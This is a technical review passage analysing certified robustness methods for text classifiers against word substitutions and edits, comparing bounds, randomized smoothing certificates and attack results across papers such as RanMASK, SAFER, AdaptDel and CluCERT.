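A bound like this could produce certificates, but the paper reports none. Its introduction mentions "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, 16.7 points more than interval training. In the results table, 84.3 per cent is the accuracy of a GBM-trained LSTM under a particle swarm attack, and the 16.7 points are its lead over an interval-trained LSTM under the same attack. The GBM-trained LSTM scores 76.8 per cent against another attack, which takes its synonyms from a dictionary. The matrix for the LSTM also covers only one reading step, so a certificate for a whole text would have to track how a change to an early word affects all later steps.

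Bouri and colleagues extend the method with S-GBT, which also limits how fast the slopes change. They bound the change in output i by

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ·|δⱼ| + ½·Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ·|δⱼ|·|δₖ|

where T limits the second derivatives. They describe this as a tighter guarantee, but it can never be tighter than the first. The first sum is already a valid bound on its own, because M limits the slopes everywhere, and the second sum is never negative. A second-order bound could improve on it by using the slopes at the original text instead of M. Penalising T may still help training, but then the evidence has to come from the results.

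Those results are also accuracies under attack. The paper's headline figure is 90.7 per cent "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, for a model that classifies only 63.3 per cent of the unaltered texts correctly. The 90.7 per cent covers only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it amounts to about 57 per cent of all texts.

The GBM figure in the same table is 67.3 per cent, copied from the earlier paper, which attacked randomly chosen texts. If that figure covers all the chosen texts, as the description implies, the reported gain of 23.4 points is a loss of about 10. After the same conversion, S-GBT scores lower than GBM for all 12 combinations of dataset, model and attack. Neither paper gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, so neither provides evidence that the gap has narrowed.

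### The cost in clean accuracy

Certified training makes models less accurate on unaltered text. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89 to 81 per cent, and the simpler model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 83 to 79 per cent. Huang and colleagues found losses of 1.9 to 5.6 points.

The IMDB model reached only 86 per cent accuracy on its training reviews, less than the ordinary model reached on reviews it had never seen, so it wasn't overfitting. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help.

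The substitution lists may be part of the problem. Jia and colleagues considered a model that gives every word the same vector as its neighbours. Because neighbours have neighbours of their own, 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words would end up with a single vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Certified training is less strict, since it requires only a margin that survives one substitution at each position. But it still pushes the model to treat neighbouring words alike, and chains of neighbours connect words with opposite meanings.

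A model can also gain certified accuracy by relying on words that the attacker isn't allowed to change. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary, since such words have no listed substitutes. But 24,389 words inside the vocabulary have no listed substitutes either, and Jia and colleagues didn't measure how much their models rely on them. Any such reliance would make certified accuracy a poor guide to robustness against an attacker with longer substitution lists.

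### Why loose intervals train better models

Bounds that certify more on an ordinary network can give lower certified accuracy when used in training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier on handwritten digits with several kinds of bounds, then certified each model with the bounds used in its training. Intervals gave 86.8 per cent certified accuracy and CROWN, a form of linear relaxation, gave 70.2 per cent, although CROWN certifies far more than intervals do on an ordinary network.

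In principle, training with a tighter method should give better results. If one method is always at least as tight as another, it can certify any weights that the looser one can. The problem must therefore lie in finding good weights, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two obstacles to doing so.

CROWN's bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly. For an input x between −1 and 1 and a weight w between −1 and 1, the lowest value of a neuron that computes relu(x + w) + 1 is always 1. CROWN uses the area rule to choose a slope of 0 or 1 for its lower line. When w is zero or slightly negative, the slope is 0 and the bound is exactly 1. When w is slightly positive, the slope is 1 and the bound is w, which is close to 0. The bound therefore drops by almost 1 as w rises just above zero, and the gradient on one side does not reflect the drop.

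The other obstacle is a very uneven loss surface. When the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN bounds each activation with lines that depend on earlier bounds, so its final bound is a ratio of polynomials. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case. Gradient descent can get stuck on such a surface before it reaches good weights.

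Loosening the bounds does not in itself help. When Jovanović and colleagues widened the intervals before each ReLU, certified accuracy fell from about 85 to 80 per cent, and widening them further reduced it to 13 per cent.

All of these experiments used images. For text, Xu and colleagues found that tighter bounds helped slightly. Using intervals in the inner layers and linear bounds at the end gave 77.4 per cent certified accuracy on the Transformer, compared with 76.6 per cent for intervals alone. On the LSTM, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

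### Do these results apply to ordinary models?

Few people would choose to use the networks that have small gaps. Jia and colleagues' best interval-trained IMDB classifier is right on 81 per cent of reviews. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, an ordinary BERT model scores 92.1 per cent on clean reviews and 10.3 per cent under the TextFooler attack. The models with certified training have one or a few layers, and Huang and colleagues expect interval bounds to loosen as networks get deeper.

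Subtracting the 0.8-point gap on a specially trained network from the gap on BERT therefore doesn't show how loose BERT's bounds are. Measurements that don't change the weights give stronger evidence about ordinary networks, such as the rise from 0.6 to 38.7 per cent on the ordinary Transformer and the exhaustive check of the ordinary synonym model. Both show large losses from failed proofs, but on small networks.

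Even though words are isolated points in the embedding space, certified training can avoid a large gap in accuracy, at least when the model can rearrange its own embedding. The boxes that Jia and colleagues use are continuous regions made up almost entirely of points that don't correspond to any word, yet the certified models are provably correct throughout them for most test texts. The nearest harmful text may still lie far outside the box, so the gap in distance could remain large.

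Jia and colleagues varied the final λ between 0.01 and 1 to produce models ranging from nearly ordinary to fully certified, but they compared only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Adding certified accuracy for each model would show whether the bounds tighten before the model's behaviour changes much. If certified accuracy rose sharply at a small λ while predictions on both original and altered texts stayed nearly the same, most of the rise would be due to slack in the original bounds.

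## Do certificates defined on words and edits avoid the gap?

A certificate can also cover every text within a given number of changed words or edits. Its region then contains only texts, so the proof doesn't have to hold at points between words in the embedding space. Most certificates of this kind apply to smoothed classifiers, which take a vote over a base model's predictions on randomly altered copies of the input. These certificates are pessimistic for a different reason, because the proof uses only the votes and so has to allow for the worst base model that could have produced them.

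### Hiding most of the words

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RanMASK, which makes copies of the input text and replaces a random selection of words in each with a mask symbol. A base model trained on masked texts labels every copy, and RanMASK returns the most common label.

A 20-word text with two words left visible in each copy has 190 possible copies, one for each pair of visible words. Suppose the base model labels 181 of them correctly, about 95 per cent, and an attacker then changes five words. In 105 copies, or 55.3 per cent, neither visible word has changed, so the label stays the same. The other 85 copies show at least one changed word. Even if the base model mislabels all 85, the correct label keeps at least 181 − 85 = 96 of the 190 votes, or 50.5 per cent. This certifies the text against any five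 changes, whatever the new words are. With six changed words, 99 copies show at least one of them. Only 82 correct votes are then guaranteed, fewer than half, so the certificate covers at most five changes.

For a text of h words with k visible and d changed, the share of copies that show a changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the correct label's share of the vote is p, the proof succeeds when p − Δ is above one half.

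The certificate is pessimistic because it assumes that one visible changed word always fools the base model. Of the 85 affected copies, only 10 show two changed words, while the other 75 show one changed word and one original. Zeng and colleagues note that a few visible changed words are often not enough to fool the base model. If the base model errs only when both visible words have changed, the smoothed classifier in this example withstands any 13 changes, but the certificate still guarantees robustness to only five.

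No proof that uses only the vote count can give a better bound, because some base model with the same 181 correct votes fails on every copy that shows a changed word, and six changes are enough to overturn its majority. The exact softmax bound, which uses only separate score ranges, has a similar limit.

If masking hides 90 per cent of the words, seven changed words leave fewer than half of the masked copies unaffected, so no text can be certified against more than six changes, even when the vote is unanimous. Zeng and colleagues certify over half of AG News texts against any five changed words, which is close to that limit.

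Masking fewer words lowers the maximum number of word changes that can be certified. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's median certified number of changes on AG News as 5 with 90 per cent of words masked and 1 with 40 per cent masked, while accuracy rises from 91.1 to 96.2 per cent with the lighter masking. The median of 1 is hard to reconcile with the theorem, because with 40 per cent masked, a single changed word is visible in 60 per cent of copies, so the proof can't guarantee a majority after even one change.

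### A shortcut that can certify too much

Zeng and colleagues tighten the bound by using the fact that an attacker can't take a correct vote from a copy that was already mislabeled. Let p be the correct label's share of the votes over all copies, and let β be its share, before the attack, over the copies in which a changed word will be visible. The guaranteed vote is then p − βΔ. But β depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues approximate it by p, and *MaskPure* does the same.

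This approximation can certify a text that isn't safe. Suppose ten of the 20 words carry the meaning, and the base model is right whenever at least one of them is visible. That happens in 145 of the 190 copies, or 76.3 per cent. For three changed words, Δ is 28.4 per cent, and the approximation gives a guaranteed vote of 54.6 per cent. But if an attacker changes three of the ten important words, and any visible changed word misleads the base model, only 91 copies, or 47.9 per cent, keep the correct label. The true β for these three words is 1, because every copy that shows one of them was labelled correctly before the attack. A radius computed with the approximation is therefore an estimate, and it can exceed the distance to a real adversarial text.

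### Swapping in synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) builds the copies from synonyms, replacing every word in each copy with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words. If the sets for "good" and "great" share 90 of their 100 words, replacing "good" with "great" leaves 90 per cent of the possible draws for that position unchanged.

For each word, the proof takes the synonym whose set overlaps least with the original's, then multiplies these overlaps. With three replaceable words at 90 per cent each, the product is 72.9 per cent, so an attacker can move the vote by at most 27.1 points. With two labels, a vote above 77.1 per cent is therefore enough for a certificate. With seven such words, the product falls below one half, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. Ye and colleagues prove that no tighter bound is possible from the vote shares alone.

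Larger sets overlap more, which helps the proof, but they also obscure the text's meaning. A convolutional classifier of IMDB reviews had a certified accuracy of 65.6 per cent with sets of 20 words, 81.2 per cent with 100 and 65.1 per cent with 1,000. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 88.5, 88.1 and 67.5 per cent respectively, so the gap with sets of 100 is at most 6.9 points.

If fewer than 100 words are linked through chains of synonyms, they all share one set. Swapping one for another then doesn't affect the vote, because the copies come from the same set either way, so the certificate for these swaps holds automatically. But the classifier also can't distinguish these words, which is harmful if the chain connects words with different meanings.

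In the same comparison, the interval method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.7 per cent of IMDB reviews with a convolutional network. Certifying outside embedding space therefore gained only 1.4 points on that kind of model. Smoothing's bigger advantage is that it works with any base model, and with BERT it raised certified accuracy to 87.35 per cent.

### Attacks on the wrong model

Ye and colleagues also report that TextFooler cut the accuracy of an ordinary BERT on IMDB from 91 to 20.1 per cent. TextFooler attacked BERT itself, not the smoothed classifier, so the 20.1 per cent is not an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy and does not contradict its certified accuracy of 87.35 per cent. Ye and colleagues correctly conclude that an attack within their synonym lists must leave the smoothed classifier at least 87.35 per cent accurate. Measuring the gap would require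 an attack on the smoothed classifier.

*Text-CRS* has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its experiments generate texts that fool an ordinary model, then give 500 of them to a smoothed one. With BERT and IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, the smoothed classifier labelled 84.4 per cent correctly with a certificate. This tests whether texts that fool the ordinary model also fool the smoothed one. An attacker who can query the smoothed classifier would instead search for texts that change its vote.

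### Deleting words at random

Masking keeps every word in its place, so its certificate covers only substitutions. A certificate that also covers insertions and deletions needs copies that vary in length. RS-Del (2023) creates them by deleting each word independently with a fixed probability, so two texts of different lengths can shrink to the same copy.

Suppose the method deletes 90 per cent of words. If the attacker replaces r words, all of the originals disappear from a share 0.9ʳ of the copies, and what remains also occurs among the copies of the altered text. The correct label's new share is therefore at least

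p − 1 + 0.9ʳ

apart from a negligible rounding term. With a vote of 95 per cent and four replaced words, this gives 60.6 per cent. Four insertions leave at least 62.3 per cent and four deletions at least 92.4 per cent, so replacements set the limit. Since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, the ceiling is again six edits.

*AdaptDel* raises that ceiling for long texts by deleting a larger share of their words. For IMDB, one version deletes 90 per cent of the words in shorter reviews and keeps about 23 words on average in longer ones. A 1,000-word review loses 97.7 per cent of its words, which raises the ceiling to 29 replacements. A variant, AdaptDel+, chooses a separate deletion rate for each range of lengths by testing on training data.

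The paper also attacks the smoothed classifiers, so it is one of the few sources with both certificates and attack results for the same model. The table compares RanMASK, deletion at a fixed rate and *AdaptDel*, all built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. SpamAssassin is a collection of emails, and LUN is a dataset for detecting unreliable news. The certified radius counts as zero for misclassified texts. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks, measured on 200 texts per dataset.

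| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Mean certified radius | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, RanMASK | 86.9% | 2.33 words | 43.0% |
| IMDB, fixed deletion | 88.3% | 2.35 edits | 53.0% |
| IMDB, AdaptDel | 88.0% | 2.86 edits | 48.5% |
| SpamAssassin, RanMASK | 97.7% | 5.09 words | 93.0% |
| SpamAssassin, fixed deletion | 97.8% | 5.03 edits | 94.5% |
| SpamAssassin, AdaptDel | 97.7% | 6.25 edits | 93.5% |
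| LUN, RanMASK | 97.9% | 4.83 words | 90.0% |
| LUN, fixed deletion | 98.2% | 4.94 edits | 95.5% |
| LUN, AdaptDel | 97.9% | 5.65 edits | 92.0% |

(One of the paper's tables labels the IMDB radii as SpamAssassin and the SpamAssassin radii as Yelp. A second table confirms the assignment used here.)

On SpamAssassin, the fixed-rate certificate averages 5.03 edits out of a possible six, so at least half of the emails must have certificates for five or more edits. Attacks not limited to six edits still fail on nearly every email. The certificates stop there mainly because the proof cannot cover more than six edits, and there is no sign from the attacks that the classifier becomes vulnerable just beyond that limit.

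The IMDB classifiers are more vulnerable. The strongest attack on each leaves only 43 to 53 per cent of reviews correctly classified. The paper doesn't report how many words the successful attacks changed, so the gap in edits is unknown. Reporting the number of edits in each successful attack alongside that review's certified radius would be enough to measure the gap.

The certified radius depends strongly on the deletion rate. Raising the minimum rate alone from 50 to 95 per cent for SpamAssassin increases the mean certified radius from 0.53 to 11.58 edits, while accuracy falls only from 98.2 to 97.7 per cent. At a rate of 50 per cent, one replaced word survives in half of the copies, so the proof can't succeed however robust the classifier is. Some of the growth may be real robustness, since each rate defines a different classifier, but a small radius at a low deletion rate is almost no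 evidence of fragility.

### Regions full of unsuitable texts

Masking and deletion certificates cover every possible replacement word, which helps against typos and unlisted synonyms, but they must also cover replacing "great" with "terrible". An accurate classifier should change its label after that swap, so a short review that depends on one word can't be certified against even one change. The nearest adversarial text with the same meaning may still be many changes away.

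Edit regions have part of the same problem as embedding balls, because they contain texts that an attacker who must preserve the original meaning could not use. On SpamAssassin, the median region certified by *AdaptDel* contains at least 10³⁸ texts, the vast majority of which must be nonsense.

The effect should be strongest where single words matter most. Zeng and colleagues certify over half of texts against five changed words on AG News, but against only two changed words on SST-2, which consists of short film reviews. *AdaptDel* certifies an average of just under one edit on Yelp, where the classifier chooses among five ratings. Short texts and low accuracy also contribute to these results, and none of the experiments separates the causes.

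Synonym smoothing largely avoids unsuitable replacements by restricting the attacker to a list, at the cost of leaving unlisted words outside the guarantee.

### Returning to an embedding ball

*Text-CRS* certifies robustness to word substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, using a different kind of random change for each. For substitutions, closer synonyms are more likely to appear in the randomly changed copies of the text, and the radius is measured by summing the replacements' closeness ranks. In a 50-word text, a radius of 200 allows every word to be replaced by its fourth-closest synonym.

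For reordering, the method shuffles words within groups. If it shuffles the entire text, every order is equally likely in the copies, so no prior reordering can affect the vote. On IMDB with BERT, certified accuracy under full shuffling was 91.8 per cent, slightly above the ordinary model's 91.5 per cent on unaltered reviews. Full shuffling removes all information about word order, but classifying film reviews rarely seems to require it.

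The insertion certificate is again defined in embedding space, and combines full shuffling with normally distributed noise on every coordinate of the word vectors. Because the text has a fixed length, an inserted word pushes out the last word or a padding symbol, and the certificate covers the insertion only if the resulting change in the word vectors lies inside an ℓ2 ball. With noise of standard deviation σ and two labels, the ball's radius is σ times the normal quantile of the vote share. The radius would be infinite if the true vote share were 1, but 100,000 noisy copies can certify at most about 3.8σ at 99.9 per cent confidence.

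At the lowest noise level for BERT, σ is 0.5, so the radius is at most 1.9. A ball of radius 2 contains only about a tenth of a word's fifty nearest neighbours, and an inserted word can be any word. Yet this noise level produces the highest certified accuracy for insertion, 90.8 per cent on IMDB. That accuracy is little evidence of how many insertions the classifier can withstand. According to *AdaptDel*, certificates of this type typically fail to cover edits of any number.

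### Smoothing for large language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it works on a language model available only through a paid interface. *CluCERT* first has a language model rank the words by importance and keeps only the top ones. It then creates copies with synonyms in random positions, groups the copies by meaning, and counts the votes in the largest group only.

With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model, the average reported radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News. RanMASK, applied to the same shortened texts, reached 1.24 and 2.78. The attack experiments used Vicuna instead, and TextBugger succeeded in 41.3 per cent of its attempts on SST-2 and 29.8 per cent on AG News. The radii and attack success rates can't be used together to measure the gap because they describe different smoothed classifiers.

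The radii are also doubtful as certificates, because the proof in *CluCERT* requires two copies to be identical whenever the changed words are hidden. This is true of RanMASK, where all hidden words look the same. *CluCERT* instead replaces the hidden words with their synonyms, so changing "thoughtful" to "polite" can change the copy even if "polite" never appears in it. Ye and colleagues account for this dependence by measuring how much the synonym sets overlap, but the proof in *CluCERT* has no such step.

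Discarding copies also inflates the vote share. Suppose 600 of 1,000 copies receive the correct label, and the largest group contains 500 copies, 450 of them correct. Keeping only that group raises the correct share from 60 to 90 per cent. The proof limits how far an attacker can move the original 60 per cent, but the certificate starts from 90, and the proof doesn't limit how changing a word can alter which copies are in the largest group. *CluCERT* also replaces a worst-case factor with the vote share, the same shortcut that failed in the 20-word example. Its radii may be useful estimates, but they aren't guaranteed lower bounds on the distance to an adversarial text.

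### Limiting the effect of one edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify a text with one run of the model and no voting. They compute a number G such that inserting, deleting or replacing one character changes the margin by at most G, in any text. Dividing a text's margin by G and rounding down gives the certified number of edits. If G is 1 and the margin is 2.6, two edits can lower the margin only to 0.6, so the label stays the same.

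Computing G requires a distance between sequences of vectors that may differ in length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use one that aligns the two sequences as cheaply as possible. Each pair of aligned vectors costs the length of their difference, and each vector without a partner costs its own length. They then bound how much each layer can enlarge this distance:

- The embedding contributes the largest distance between two character vectors or the length of the longest one, whichever is greater.
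- A convolution that reads q neighbouring positions passes one changed vector on to q outputs, so its factor is the sum of the norms of its q weight matrices.
- A ReLU never increases the distance.
- The output layer contributes the norm of the difference between the weights of the two labels.

G is the product of these factors. It is usually too large, because the edit that most affects one layer may not be the one that most affects the next. On SST-2, ordinary training produced a G between 129 and 2,850, depending on the norm. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its factor during training, which keeps G at 1 or below.

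They trained three versions of each classifier, one per norm. For each classifier, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Unaltered texts | One edit, under attack | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.20 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.26 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
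| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |

Exhaustive checking had already ruled out missed attacks as a significant cause of the gap at one edit. This certificate also involves no sampling and no empty space between words, so the bound on G must account for almost all of the one-edit gap, including 36 points on IMDB. A second edit lowers IMDB accuracy under attack by another 8 points but certified accuracy by 25. The certificate assumes that every edit does the worst-case damage, while most real edits probably do much less.

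The certificate takes a few milliseconds, while checking every one-edit version of an AG News text takes 15 to 29 seconds. But it doesn't yet extend to Transformers, because standard attention has no finite limit on how fast its output can change, and a single character edit can alter how the model splits a text into tokens.

### Pessimism, sampling and weak attacks

For smoothed classifiers, sampling further reduces the number of changes that can be certified. In the 20-word example, certifying five changes requires a vote above 94.7 per cent, and the true vote is 95.3 per cent. If 1,000 random copies show the same 95.3 per cent, the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound is about 94 per cent, so the certificate covers only four changes. Certifying the fifth would take about 5,000 copies.

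More copies help most when the vote is close to a threshold. With 4,000 copies and a unanimous vote, the confidence bound on the vote share is already above 99.9 per cent, so further sampling couldn't raise a masking or deletion certificate above its maximum. With the noise in *Text-CRS*, the radius for a unanimous vote is finite only because the number of samples is limited, so more copies always increase it. Sampling also makes the guarantee probabilistic. *AdaptDel* uses 95 per cent confidence, so an occasional certified radius may be too large.

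Attacks on smoothed classifiers are probably weaker than attacks on ordinary ones. *AdaptDel* uses 100 copies per prediction during attacks, so each of the 3,000 permitted queries takes 100 times as much computation as a query to the base model. The votes are also noisy: measured accuracy on the same 200 IMDB reviews, before any words were changed, ranged from 86.0 to 89.0 per cent between attacks. A search that compares small differences between candidates can easily choose one because of this noise. Noise can also produce a false success, when the correct label loses the vote over 100 copies of an altered text but would win it over 4,000.

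For short texts with few visible words, a different kind of enumeration could show how much of the gap comes from pessimism in the certificate rather than weak attacks. A masked copy depends only on its visible words. If each word in the 20-word text has 20 substitutes and each copy shows two words, there are 21²⁰ possible texts but only 190 × 21² = 83,790 possible copies. Running the base model once on each copy would give the exact vote for every text. Finding the text with the worst vote would still be hard, but the search would need no further model runs and would have no sampling noise. If an altered text just beyond the certified number of changes loses the vote, the certificate is nearly exact. A proof that no such text exists would show how much of the gap comes from assuming the worst about the base model.
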